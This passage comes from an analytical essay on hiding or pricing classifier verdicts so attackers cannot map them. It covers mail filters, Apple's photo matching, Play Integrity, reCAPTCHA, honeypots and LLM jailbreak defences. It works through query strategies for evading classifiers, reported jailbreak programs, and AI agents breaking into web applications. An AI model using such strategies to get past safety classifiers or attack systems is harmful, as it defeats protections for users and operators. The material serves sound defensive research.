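| Periodic check, 30 matches or fewer | Nothing | No pictures and no exact count, because phones also send synthetic vouchers that look like matches |
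| Periodic check, more than 30 matches | Nothing | The number of real matches and a low-resolution copy of each |
| Second hash | Nothing | Whether the copies also match a private fingerprint |
| Human review | Nothing | Whether the copies show abuse |
| Account action | That Apple has disabled the account | Nothing new |

The second hash is the closest thing in this design to the mail filter's server check. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* points out that it has to be secret as well as independent of the first, because otherwise an attacker might make a picture that matches both. Keeping it on the servers also means that if it leaked, Apple could replace it and have the child-safety organisations recompute their fingerprints, without changing the software on anyone's phone.

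In August 2021 a developer extracted a version of NeuralHash from iOS 14.3, and a researcher used it to produce two different pictures with the same hash. Apple replied that this was not the final version and that a second, non-public algorithm would check matches on its servers, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version*. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too. If Green was right, protection against forgery would have depended on the reviewers, the private second hash and the secrecy of the list.

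### What a test picture would reveal

Since nobody ever probed the deployed system, what an attacker could have learned from it is a matter of reasoning from the published design.

A saboteur who wants to frame somebody might know the NeuralHash of one abuse image on the list, make a harmless picture with the same NeuralHash, and want to find out whether the picture also matches under the second hash. Uploading it once achieves nothing because one match is far below the threshold, but uploading 31 copies might be enough. The protocol's definitions count uploads with separate identifiers, so copies of the same picture can presumably add up. A saboteur with altered software could even skip the forgery and feed the chosen hash straight into the protocol.

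Apple's servers would then open the vouchers and apply the second hash. If the picture failed this check, the case would end. If it passed, a reviewer would see that it was harmless and close the case. The account would stay open either way, so the saboteur would not learn whether the picture had fooled the second hash. This is close to the ideal, in which an attacker sees the same thing whichever verdict the server reaches.

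An account closes only if reviewers conclude that they are looking at abuse images. Someone who uploaded altered versions of real ones, to see which alterations defeat the matching, could therefore learn something from a closure. But it would come late and would show only that more than 30 of the account's pictures matched and that a reviewer agreed. To test one alteration at a time, the attacker would need a new account for each, and every positive result would come with a report to the authorities. Few evaders would bother, and Educated Guesswork observes that they could avoid the whole system by switching off photo storage in iCloud.

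The proof that a client learns only the length of the list applies only to the messages that the protocol sends. It does not cover Apple's later actions, such as closing an account, so a client can still learn whatever those actions reveal, however good the cryptography is.

Human review also takes up staff time. Nicholas Weaver, a researcher quoted by MacRumors, thought a forger could do no more than "annoy Apple's response team with garbage images" until Apple filtered them out. The second hash does that filtering. Without it, anyone with a stock of colliding images could have used up the reviewers' time.

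### Verdicts that pass through the client unread

Some services in use today also keep the verdict from the client, though they hide the outcome less thoroughly. Google's Play Integrity service lets the maker of an Android app check that a request comes from a genuine copy of the app on a genuine device. According to Google's *Make a standard API request*, the app asks Google for a token and passes it to the app maker's server. The token carries the verdict through the phone in encrypted form, so the phone's owner cannot read it. The server then sends the token to Google, which decrypts it and returns the verdict.

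In the last step on Google's list, the app maker's server sends its decision to the app. Suppose a bank refuses payments from phones that fail the check. A thief with a doctored phone never sees the verdict but sees that the payment failed. Encrypting the verdict hides details such as whether Google objected to the app, the device or the account, but the attacker can still label each attempt as accepted or refused.

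Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* advises against answering with a plain "allow" or "deny". It suggests a range of responses, such as allowing the request, allowing it with limits, allowing it with limits after a CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from programs) and denying it. Google's reason is that a range is "harder to replicate", which makes sense if the concern is an attacker faking the server's replies. But a range may help an attacker who wants to map the check, because four possible replies can carry two bits of information instead of one, and "allow with limits" suggests that the device is near the line between allowed and denied. The same page recommends error messages that help users fix the problem. Honest customers need these messages, but the messages also point an attacker towards the test that failed.

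The reCAPTCHA v3 service, also Google's, rates visitors to a website without giving them a puzzle. A score of 1.0 means the visit is very likely genuine, and 0.0 means it very likely comes from a bot. Some scores come with reasons, such as higher than normal traffic from one source, according to Google's *Interpret assessments for websites*. The visitor's browser handles only a token, which the site's server exchanges for the score and any reasons, so the visitor sees neither.

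In *reCAPTCHA v3*, Google advises site owners to "take action behind the scenes instead of blocking traffic". Its examples vary a good deal in how much they hide. A shop that prioritises real sales over those from suspected bots reveals little to a bot's operator, because an order can be slow for many reasons. A social network that sends a risky comment to moderation also leaves the operator in some doubt. But a site that asks for a second proof of identity after a low score reveals its verdict, at least to an operator who can log in from an ordinary browser and compare.

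An attacker may also be able to get around the secrecy by becoming a customer. Any developer can use these services, so an attacker could presumably register an app or website and read Google's verdicts on their own phone or browser. reCAPTCHA's scores would be only a rough guide, since they depend partly on each site's traffic.

Chrome's scam detection hides less than a system that withholds its verdict or delays it. The user never sees how Google weighed the signals from the on-device model. But if the verdict is "scam", Chrome shows a warning, so a scammer can check the verdict by opening the page in Chrome.

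According to Bawa and colleagues, Chrome sends the model's signals to Google only for people who have chosen Enhanced Protection. Everyone else benefits later, when Google adds the newly discovered sites to its blocklists. This delay does not slow an attacker, who can switch Enhanced Protection on.

### What a week's delay costs an attacker

If the mail provider reports every verdict truthfully but seven days late, an attacker running a ten-query binary search must wait a week for each answer before choosing the next query. Locating one crossing of the decision boundary then takes ten weeks.

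The attacker can get the same precision without waiting for each answer. If the interval is divided into 1,024 equal segments, the attacker sends a message at each of the 1,023 divisions on the first day and a week later looks for the place where "allow" changes to "block". This takes one round instead of ten, but about half of the messages lie on the blocked side, so the server flags roughly 512 of them instead of five.

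There are compromises between the two. With $m$ messages in each round, $r$ rounds divide the interval into $(m+1)^r$ segments. All of the following plans give 1,024 segments. The averages assume that the crossing is equally likely to lie in any segment.

| Rounds | Messages per round | Total messages | Flagged on average | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 70 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 7.5 | 35 |
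| 2 | 31 | 62 | 31 | 14 |
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 511.5 | 7 |

Sending five extra messages halves the search time, so delay is a weak defence against this search if messages are free. It is much stronger if the provider also punishes the sender of each flagged message. If each flagged message loses the attacker an account, the seven-day plan uses up about 512 accounts and the 70-day plan only five, so the attacker has to choose between searching slowly and being conspicuous.

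The attacker also doesn't have to wait out the delay separately for each feature. In the linear filter with 64 features, every search starts from the same allowed message and none depends on the others, so the attacker can run all 64 at once and recover the whole filter in 70 days, with the same 640 queries as before. Running the searches one after another would take more than 12 years.

Delay most hinders attacks in which each round of queries depends on the results of the last. If each round took a week, an attack that needed 100 sequential rounds would take almost two years. By then the provider would probably have retrained the classifier several times, and the attacker's early results would describe a version no longer in use.

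### Batched penalties

A fixed delay postpones the verdict but doesn't hide which message it applies to. If the delay is seven days, an attacker who sends one test message a day and loses the account on the 19th knows that the message from the 12th was responsible. The provider can prevent this by collecting verdicts and acting on all of them at once. If it closes accounts only on the first of the month, the attacker can't tell from the date of a ban which message caused it.

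The ban itself also reveals little if the account has sent many tests. Suppose an account sends 300 messages, each with an even chance of being flagged, and a single flag is enough for a ban. The chance that the account survives is $2^{-300}$, so the attacker could have predicted the ban with near certainty and learns almost nothing from it.

To learn more, the attacker has to spread the tests across accounts. If each account sends one message, a ban again reveals the verdict on that message. The provider can make the search take more messages by using a threshold like Apple's. If it bans only accounts with more than 30 flagged messages, the attacker can send 31 copies of each test. A ten-step search then takes 310 messages, of which about 155 are flagged, compared with five out of ten before. But the attacker still loses about five accounts, and every ordinary phisher can now send 30 flagged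 messages per account without being banned. A provider that recognised the copies and counted them once would do better, although the attacker could vary the wording in ways that do not affect the verdict.

Delayed verdicts are familiar in online games as ban waves. A game company notes which accounts are using cheating software, leaves them alone for a few weeks and then bans them together. The developer of the software learns that the company can detect it, but struggles to work out which update or feature gave it away. Until then, honest players keep losing to cheaters the company has already identified.

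### Harm during the wait

The main objection to telling attackers late is that the victims wait too. Stein, Chen and Mangla describe the problem from inside a large service in *Facebook Immune System*. In March 2011 their system was checking 25 billion user actions a day for phishing, spam and fake accounts. They divide the contest with an attacker into four phases. In the first, the attack runs undetected. In the second, Facebook has detected it but is still preparing a response. In the third, the response works and the attacker has not yet noticed. In the fourth, the attacker has noticed and is looking for a way round it. Facebook tries to make the first two phases short and the last two long.

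Hiding outcomes lengthens the third phase. Attackers send "canaries", test messages that show whether a campaign is still getting through. Facebook tried to make these useless by letting a suspected phishing account see its own phishing messages while hiding them from the people it had targeted.

This partly answers the objection, because Facebook protected the victims immediately and delayed only the attacker's discovery of that protection. A provider can do the same whenever it can make an account harmless without closing it. Suppose a phisher sends 1,000 messages a day and the mail provider waits seven days before banning the account. If the ban is the only protection, 7,000 more messages reach people before it takes effect. If the provider silently drops each message that the server check flags, those messages reach nobody, and the ban can wait until the end of the month.

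When protection does have to wait, the harm can grow quickly. Stein and colleagues plot a phishing attack that began with a small set of accounts, tricked other users into giving up their passwords and used their accounts to send more messages. The attack grew for hours before Facebook detected it in the eighth. Stein and colleagues would rather act today with 2% false positives, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than tomorrow with 1%, when it affects 100,000.

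They allow that some responses can be delayed or batched, but say that many classifications have to happen while the user is waiting, which for Facebook meant within 50 milliseconds. Chat happens in real time. Blocking an unwanted friend request makes more sense to the sender at the moment of sending it. Some actions use so many resources that letting them through would damage the system. Apple could more easily delay its checks because its plan dealt with copies, in private storage, of pictures that child-safety organisations already knew about, and a weekly check would have stopped them about as well as an instant one.

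Silent dropping hides the verdict only if the sender and the recipient are different people. An attacker who owns both accounts can send a message from one to the other and see whether it arrives. The invented mail app also shows the recipient a notice. Removing the notice would make the attacker's work a little harder, since a missing message might just be late. But it would also leave honest recipients unaware that the filter had blocked, for example, a real letter from their bank, and providers may have a duty to explain such decisions.

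A web browser has to show its verdict to the person who opens a page, because that is the person it is protecting. Chrome cannot block a page without revealing that it has done so, and malicious sites vanish so quickly that a warning an hour late would usually protect nobody. Google can still withhold the score and the reasons, so that a scammer learns only whether the page was blocked, which is a hard label. However, UK AISI defeated Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers with a search that needed only hard labels.

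## The case for sending false signals

A provider that has to give some answer can give a false one. The argument for doing so is that a misled attacker wastes more effort than a refused one. A refusal prompts an attacker to try something else, whereas a convincing lie can end the search or send it in the wrong direction. A phisher who wrongly believes that a template gets past the mail filter may stop testing, build a campaign on it and never find out that nobody received it. Facebook used the same idea when it let phishing accounts see messages that it hid from everyone else.

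### Apple's decoys hid matches from Apple

Apple's photo-matching plan included decoys to hide the number of real matches from Apple itself, not to keep attackers from learning which photos had matched. According to TidBITS's *FAQ about Apple's Expanded Protections for Children*, each phone would occasionally upload a synthetic voucher that corresponded to no photo. The voucher held dummy data, with random data in place of a share of the account's key, but the phone built its outer layer so that it always opened on Apple's server like a real match. Phones would send enough of these vouchers to give an ordinary account roughly as many apparent matches as the threshold of 30. Apple could then not tell whether an account with a few dozen apparent matches had five real ones or none.

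Synthetic vouchers therefore protected the user's privacy from Apple. They could not hide anything from the phone's owner, because the phone made them and anyone who controlled it could tell which were fake. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary* credits private set intersection, not the synthetic vouchers, with keeping users from learning whether a photo matched.

Open Privacy, a Canadian non-profit, criticizes the decoys even in their intended role. In *A Closer Look at Fuzzy Threshold PSI (ftPSI-AD)*, it complains that the designers wanted the server to have "some uncertainty" about the number of matches but never said how much. In *obfuscated apples*, it argues that this kind of hiding can be defeated even if the people who run the system are honest.

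A decoy meant to deny an attacker an oracle must go from the server to the client. It must make the outcome of a "block" verdict look like the outcome of an "allow" verdict, and it must pass every test that the attacker has the resources to run.

### Random verdicts

Suppose the mail provider flips each verdict with probability $p$, independently each time, and acts on the result. An attacker can send the same message $n$ times and take a majority vote. If $p$ is below one half, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the vote is wrong:

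$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \leq e^{-2n(1/2 - p)^2}.$$

At $p = 0.2$ the exponent is $-0.18n$, so the formula gives an error below 1% after 26 repeats. The formula overestimates the error, and by exact calculation 13 repeats are enough.

Recovering the linear filter with 64 features takes 640 correct answers in a row, because one wrong answer ruins a binary search. Each vote must therefore be more reliable. The table uses the same formula to show how many queries an attacker needs to recover the whole filter with 99% confidence.

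| Verdicts flipped | Repeats to learn one verdict | Queries to recover the filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 640 |
| 5% | 12 | 17,920 |
| 10% | 15 | 22,400 |
| 20% | 26 | 39,680 |
| 30% | 58 | 88,960 |
| 40% | 231 | 354,560 |

An attacker could use a more efficient method than a simple vote. But flipping 20% of the verdicts cuts the information in each answer from one bit to 0.28 bits, so no method can reliably recover the filter with fewer than about 2,300 queries.

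This makes the filter much worse. At $p = 0.2$, one in five legitimate messages that reach the server check disappears, and one in five phishing messages that it would have caught gets through. If the server used to allow 3% of a phisher's drafts, it now allows about 22% of them. Honest users have to deal with the noise every day, while the attacker has to deal with it only while searching. At $p = 0.5$ the attacker learns nothing, because the server blocks or allows each message at random.

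The provider could sometimes block a message that should pass but never let phishing through. Every "allow" would then be genuine. If the provider flips 20% of "allow" verdicts to "block", a message that should pass has less than a 1% chance of being blocked three times in a row, so an attacker can test it by sending three copies.

The provider can also make the noise depend on the message. It feeds the message and a secret key into a function whose output looks random, and flips the verdict if the output falls in the lowest fifth of its range. The same message then always gets the same answer, so repeating it reveals nothing new. But the attacker can add a different harmless word to each of 26 copies. Each copy then gets its own noise, and the majority vote works again unless the added words change the true verdict.

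Keyed noise also makes mistakes permanent. An honest sender whose message vanishes under fresh noise can send it again and will probably succeed, but under keyed noise the same message fails every time. A phisher needs about five variants on average to find one that the keyed noise lets through, and can then send that variant to a million people.

### Sending the same message until it passes

An attacker who wants only one message to pass does not need a majority vote. If the server check blocks a phishing message 80% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten identical copies gets through is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%.

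An attacker who sees only hard labels can resubmit the same input to a randomised classifier, without improving it, until the classifier gets it wrong. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until their parents give in. If the classifier labels the input correctly with probability $p$, it gets all $N$ submissions right with probability $p^N$. Resubmitting doesn't help against a classifier that always gives the same answer.

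Randomised smoothing is a defence that adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. One experiment compared it with a version that used the same noise patterns for every picture. As the number of attempts grew, the random version became less accurate than the fixed one, even when each answer combined 100 noisy copies.

Fixing the noise weakened at least one defence, DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then uses an image-generating model to clean it up. Under attack, DiffPure classified 88% of pictures correctly in its original form, 67% with a single fixed noise pattern, and 83% when it alternated between two patterns. These attackers had full access to the model, which someone probing a private server check does not have. Lucas and colleagues accept that randomness makes a classifier harder to attack through queries alone.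 Randomness slows down an attacker who is mapping the decision boundary, but it helps one who already has a borderline message and can keep sending it.

A very large number of possible random choices may not help much either. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that an attacker can often build an input that works for a moderate number of random choices and also works for new ones.

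### Fake success for automated jailbreaks

A chatbot can mislead attackers more selectively by sending false replies only when it detects a harmful request. Most automated jailbreak programs work in a loop. One model writes a prompt, the chatbot replies, and a second model, the judge, scores the reply so that the program can write a better prompt. The judge can easily recognise a refusal, but it may score a harmless reply as a success if the reply looks like compliance.

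Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, work out how much this can help. Suppose that every prompt would produce a harmful reply if the defence did not intervene, that the defence misses a share $b$ of these replies, and that the judge recognises every real success but also accepts a share $g$ of the decoys. The share of apparent successes that are real is then

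$$\frac{b}{b + g(1 - b)}.$$

With refusals, $g$ is zero and every apparent success is real, so the attacker only has to keep trying until the defence misses something. With decoys, if the defence misses 1% of harmful replies and the judge accepts 80% of decoys, only about 1 in 80 apparent successes is real. An attacker who can check only one by hand has a 1.2% chance of finding a real one, however many prompts the program has tried. The chance rises to 12% with ten checks and 71% with a hundred.

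They also built a simple decoy generator. It writes an encouraging opening, shuffles the words of the attacker's prompt and expands them into a harmless passage, then ends with a follow-up question. They ran three attack programs on 50 harmful requests against two chatbots, Vicuna and a version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed. A separate filter checked each reply and replaced the harmful ones with either a refusal or a decoy.

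| Attack program | Chatbot | Real successes with refusals | Real successes with decoys | Average rounds with refusals | Average rounds with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz | Vicuna | 20% | 0% | 37.5 | 6.8 |
| GPTFuzz | Altered Llama 3 | 20% | 2% | 34.0 | 6.4 |
| PAIR | Vicuna | 10% | 0% | 45.4 | 20.4 |
| PAIR | Altered Llama 3 | 10% | 0% | 41.4 | 15.8 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Vicuna | 6% | 0% | 18.8 | 19.2 |
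| AutoDAN-Turbo | Altered Llama 3 | 16% | 0% | 16.3 | 13.0 |

The decoys cut real successes sharply, mostly by ending attacks early rather than by wasting the attacker's effort. GPTFuzz and PAIR stopped as soon as their judge classified a response as a success, so they made far fewer attempts than they did against refusals. An attacker could change that rule, let the program collect hundreds of apparent successes and check them afterwards. The outcome would then depend on how much effort the checking takes.

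Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, use a more elaborate generator. When the chatbot refuses a request, a second model receives a short summary of the request and writes a fake answer, such as a meaningless string of emoji that supposedly encodes the instructions. A third model stands in for the attacker's judge, and the second model revises the answer until the third accepts it or the system reaches a limit on attempts. The second model never sees the original request, which lowers the risk that it writes something actually harmful.

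They tested six chatbots against four attack programs on four sets of requests. The average attack success rate fell by 61 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B, the chatbot that improved most, and by 11 points for GPT-5-mini, which was already hard to attack. The system was less effective against X-Teaming, a program that spreads its attack over a conversation. X-Teaming still succeeded on 64% of one set of requests against Qwen2.5-32B, down from 99%. The system sends a decoy only after the chatbot has refused, so it cannot help if the chatbot never detects the attack.

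Zhao and colleagues also tried to measure how much accurate refusals help an attacker. They ran PAIR against a filter that refused 88% of the harmful prompts in the first round. The cumulative share of successful attacks rose from 12% after one round to 26%, 36%, 80% and 100% after five. They conclude that the refusals guided the attacker towards better prompts. The jump in the fourth round suggests that the prompts had improved. But a cumulative share cannot fall, and the results appear to cover only attacks that eventually succeeded, in which case the final 100% was inevitable. They also did not run the same attack without informative refusals, so the test cannot show how much of the rise came from the refusals and how much from repeated attempts.

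### Wasting the attacker's time

*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep the attacker busy rather than end the attack by handing over a fake prize. It divides the work among four language-model agents. One stalls with slow, vague replies, and another gives answers that seem to bring the attacker closer to success. A third records the attacker's methods, and the fourth coordinates the others and decides how strongly to respond.

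The test of HoneyTrap used 100 prepared conversations in which harmless questions gradually turn into a harmful request. With HoneyTrap in place, attacks succeeded 6% of the time against both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 9% against Gemini 1.5 Pro and 14% against Llama 3.1. The best competing defence for each model let through between 11% and 26% of attacks. HoneyTrap gave misleading replies in 53% to 67% of cases, about twice as often as the best of the other defences. Language models classified which replies were misleading, so these figures do not measure how many real attackers would have believed the replies. The chatbots tested were also several generations older than those in use at the end of 2026.

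The evidence on wasted effort is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues report that attacks on GPT-3.5 used 39% to 62% more resources than under other defences, but they also give the increase as 19.8 times a baseline they don't specify. The defender uses more resources too, because it has to generate the other half of each conversation. HoneyTrap takes 1.2 to 1.5 seconds per exchange, and the system handles about a fifth fewer requests per second.

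Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, build the deception into the chatbot itself by training it to prefer a useless answer to a harmful one. If its safeguards fail, the attacker is then more likely to get something that only looks dangerous. The provider does not need to detect the attack.

In their training examples, a decoy's success depended on which judge checked it. A group of ordinary automated judges flagged 90.6% of the decoy answers as harmful, close to the 93.3% they flagged among truly harmful answers. A stricter judge, told to look for practical usefulness and watch for decoys, found 36.1% of the decoys usable, compared with 78.2% of the harmful answers. Anyone, including an attacker, can download and run the stricter judge, though it is slower and more expensive than the others. If the stricter judge is right, more than a third of the decoys contained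 some usable help.

The training lowered average attack success in seven of eight settings, by between 5 and 21 percentage points. In the eighth, which combined the training with another defence on Llama 3, success rose from 47% to 55% against an attacker that adapted to the model.

### Decoys for automated web attackers

AI agents that break into websites also rely on what their target shows them. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to identify such agents with decoys. Before the site goes live, a language model reads its source code, predicts where an attacker will attack, and plants fake pages and passwords. If a visitor opens a fake page, uses a fake password or attacks one of the predicted weak points, a router sends all of that visitor's later requests to a separate, harmless copy of the site with its own fake secrets.

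The researchers attacked 40 vulnerable web applications with Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, and with ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies had used in real intrusions. Opus 4.8 compromised 26 applications without the defence and 5 with it. ARTEX compromised 20 without it and none with it, although only 31 of its 40 defended runs were valid. On 20 other applications that had not been used in designing the defence, ARTEX compromised 15 without it and none with it.

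ARTEX's attacks often still worked, but on the copy, as happened with 14 of the 40 applications and 12 of the 20. The router typically identified ARTEX after five or six requests. Across this defence and an expanded version of it, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs, so its operator would have received false information. Opus 4.8 never did so in 80 runs.

These results do not show that misleading an attacker works better than blocking one. Roh and colleagues compared their system with no defence and did not test a router that blocked the same visitors. Blocking after the sixth request might have protected the sites equally well, at least until the attacker came back under another identity.

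Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) offer better evidence in *AgentSnare* that decoys can waste an agent's effort. Their system invents files, passwords and database records as the agent explores, and keeps track of them so that later answers agree with earlier ones. They tested four AI models on 15 web applications, with three attempts at each. Without a defence, the models broke in for 29 of the 60 combinations of model and application. With AgentSnare, they never broke in, and about half of their actions went into the decoy.

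Website operators use a simpler version against crawlers, the programs that collect web pages in bulk. In 2025, Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects traffic for many websites, introduced AI Labyrinth to trap crawlers that ignore a site's rules. It uses hidden links to lead them into a series of AI-generated pages. The crawler wastes time on worthless text and reveals that it is a program by following links that human visitors do not see.

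### When the attacker can check the prize

A false success works only while checking it takes more effort than the attacker is willing to make. Soosahabi and Namsani's model excludes cases in which the attacker can test every result easily and directly, such as by trying a stolen key.

A phisher can check the mail filter's real verdict by mailing a second account, and a scammer can check Chrome's by opening the page. The mail provider could deliver the test message and hide the rest of the campaign, but only if it knew that the two accounts belonged to the same person. By contrast, an attacker given false instructions for a dangerous chemical process may need expertise, materials and weeks of work to find out that they are wrong.

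Wang and colleagues planted 13 fixed decoys around the same 15 applications, and the models still broke into 29 of the 60 combinations, as many as without a defence. The agents ignored six of the decoys because these did not fit what they were looking for, and gave up on five others after one or two quick checks.

Knowing that decoys exist helps attackers too. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) gave an AI attacker a guide to the telltale signs of common decoy systems. The attacker correctly identified 97% of the decoys, compared with 19% without the guide. AgentSnare did better against a forewarned attacker, perhaps because it has fewer fixed signs to recognise. When Wang and colleagues tested it against an attacker that had been warned about decoys, the attacker still did not break into any of the 15 applications, but 78% of its claimed successes rested on fake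 evidence, compared with 96.5% without the warning.

### Honest users who receive a decoy

Any system that sends decoys to flagged users will also send them to honest users it flags by mistake. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. If it flags 99% of the attacks and only 0.1% of the honest requests, it sends decoys in response to 990 attacks and 999 honest requests.

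An honest user who gets a refusal can rephrase the request, complain or go elsewhere. One who gets a fake answer may act on it, and one whose mail app falsely reports that a message was delivered won't know to phone instead. Such users also never learn that there is a decision to appeal. Soosahabi and Namsani did not study how their decoys affect honest users, and say that a clear refusal may sometimes be necessary. Zhao and colleagues found that their system did not change chatbots' scores on a standard test of following instructions. But the system acts only after the chatbot refuses, so a test of ordinary requests reveals little about its effect on people who are wrongly refused.

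A provider can reduce the harm to legitimate visitors by waiting for stronger evidence before it sends false signals. Roh and colleagues ran a program that browsed the site like an ordinary visitor after each of 117 defended runs, and the router never sent it to the fake copy. However, the program only followed links and did not log in, search or upload anything. A real visitor whom the router misclassified would stay on the fake site, because the router never moves anyone back.

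Waiting also gives the attacker truthful answers to early requests. If the mail provider could recognise a prober after six messages and lie from then on, an attacker would need about 107 accounts to collect the 640 truthful answers that reveal the linear filter.

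## The case for making each flagged query expensive

A provider can safely show attackers true verdicts if collecting enough of them takes more effort than the attack is worth. In the mail example, the app still shows a notice when the server blocks a message, and nobody gets a false answer. But each flagged message counts against the account that sent it, and the provider slows down, suspends or closes accounts that collect too many. The provider can apply these penalties using only the verdicts the server has already reached, whereas a decoy is useful only once the provider suspects somebody.

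Debenedetti and colleagues write the attacker's bill as

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}}.$$

Here $Q_{\text{total}}$ is the number of queries, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ is the number that the classifier labels as bad, $c_0$ is the cost of sending any query, and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of a flagged one. $c_0$ covers things like bandwidth and waiting time, while $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is mostly a share of the cost of a lost account. If a new account costs $7 and the provider closes it at the seventh flagged query, each flagged query costs the attacker $1.

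Earlier researchers ranked attacks only by total queries. Debenedetti and colleagues also counted flagged queries, which made up between 50% and 84% of the total in the attacks they measured. RayS, the attack that needed the fewest queries, typically took 328 to disguise a picture, and 244 of those were flagged. If a service closed each account at its first flagged query, RayS would use up 244 accounts on one picture.

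### Eggs and line searches

Attacks collect so many flags because most of them repeatedly measure the distance to the decision boundary by binary search, and about half of the midpoints fall on the blocked side. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to a puzzle about finding the highest floor of a tall building from which a dropped egg survives, where each flagged query is a broken egg. Someone with plenty of eggs can use binary search, but with only one egg they have to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time, because the first break ends the experiment.

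Suppose 1,000 small steps lead from a message that the server allows to one that it blocks. The attacker could search for the boundary in three ways:

- A binary search takes about 10 queries, of which 5 are flagged on average.
- A line search starts at the allowed end and moves one step at a time until the server blocks a message. It takes up to 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged.
- A two-stage search moves 32 steps at a time until the server blocks a message, returns to the last allowed point and continues in single steps. It takes at most 63 queries, of which 2 are flagged.

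The cheapest choice depends on the ratio of $c_{\text{flagged}}$ to $c_0$. The table gives the total cost of each search in multiples of $c_0$.

| Search | Ratio 10 | Ratio 100 | Ratio 1,000 | Ratio 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 60 | 510 | 5,010 | 50,010 |
| Two-stage | 83 | 263 | 2,063 | 20,063 |
| Line | 1,010 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 11,000 |

Binary search is the cheapest of the three up to a ratio of about 18, two-stage search is cheapest from there to about 940, and line search is cheapest above that. Line search would become cheapest at a lower ratio if the table used its average length, about 500 queries, instead of its maximum. If the provider raises the ratio from 100 to 10,000, an attacker pays 98 times as much by staying with binary search, or 42 times as much by switching from two-stage search to line search.

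The same methods work on the linear filter with 64 features and 1,024 possible places for each crossing. Binary search needs 640 messages, about 320 of them flagged. A two-stage search needs up to 4,032, with 128 flagged, and a line search needs up to 65,472, with 64 flagged. If the provider closes an account at its seventh flag, the attacker needs 46 accounts for binary search, 19 for the two-stage search and 10 for the line search. Ten accounts is not many for a complete copy of the filter, though the line search also requires sending a lot of harmless mail.

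This kind of saving is harder in some parts of an attack. Several image attacks test small random changes to a picture that already lies on the boundary, to find out which way the boundary slopes. About half of those changes land on the blocked side, and the attacker cannot know in advance which ones. The savings therefore vary between attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues' adapted version of RayS made 2.1 to 2.4 times fewer flagged queries than the original, but 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged ones. Among attacks of another type, designed to keep the overall change to a picture small, their stealthiest made only 1.5 to 1.8 times fewer flagged queries and needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. They think attacks like that make sense only if a flagged query costs about 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

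Delayed answers make line searches impractical, because the attacker has to see each answer before sending the next message. If answers take a week, a line search over 1,024 segments could last 1,023 weeks, or almost 20 years.

### Twelve accounts or twenty-five

Debenedetti and colleagues also tried RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images, which rates each picture from 1 to 5. They counted a 4 or a 5 as a flag. In tests on 200 pictures, the original attack typically needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, to get a picture past the detector with a set amount of alteration. The adapted attack needed 311 queries, 79 of them flagged. The alterations were visible, but the pictures were still explicit. By the cost formula, the adapted attack is cheaper once a flag costs about as much as an ordinary query, because it uses 86 more queries but draws 93 fewer flags.

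The company behind the detector charges the same price for every query, whatever the picture shows. To estimate what the attack would cost on a social network, the researchers used Meta's published rules. In October 2023, Facebook stopped users from posting for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. An attacker who moved to a new account after every seven flags would need about 12 accounts for the adapted attack and 25 for the original. Facebook also let users upload 1,000 photos to an album. The researchers guessed from limits like this that one account could send 1,000 to 10,000 times as many unflagged queries as flagged ones, which would put the ratio of a flagged query's cost to an unflagged query's cost in the same range.

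Those are 2023 figures, but the seven-strike rule has survived. Meta's *Restricting accounts*, last updated in November 2024, still gives one day for seven strikes, followed by three days for eight, seven days for nine and 30 days for ten or more. Smaller restrictions, for example on posting in groups, can start at the second strike. However, Meta's *Disabling accounts*, updated in July 2025, warns that the company may remove an account after five strikes, and after a single one for the worst violations. An attacker therefore can't be sure how many flags an account will survive, and the number of accounts needed changes accordingly:

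| Flags per account | Accounts for the adapted attack | Accounts for the original attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 172 |
| 5 | 16 | 35 |
| 7 | 12 | 25 |
| 10 | 8 | 18 |

To collect ten flags on one account, the attacker would have to wait through 11 days of restrictions, and Meta would have to leave the account open. Meta sometimes closes an account without counting strikes first. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) describes an Instagram account that Meta closed permanently in February 2026 because of its name and profile picture. The account had posted nothing else. The board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has taken up the case.

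An attacker with twelve accounts could get one altered picture past the detector, but would have to start again for the next picture. Penalties deter this kind of attack better than they deter an attack whose result can be reused. UK AISI found a reusable attack on Anthropic's classifier in a search that took 660,000 queries, using accounts exempt from bans. If half of those queries had been flagged and an attacker had lost an account at every seventh flag, the search would have required about 47,000 accounts.

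A transfer attack prepared on an unrelated model avoids these penalties but fails more often because it is not fitted to the target. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that an attacker who trains a surrogate on the target's own answers needs examples of what the target blocks as well as what it allows. Collecting the blocked examples means sending flagged queries and incurring the penalties.

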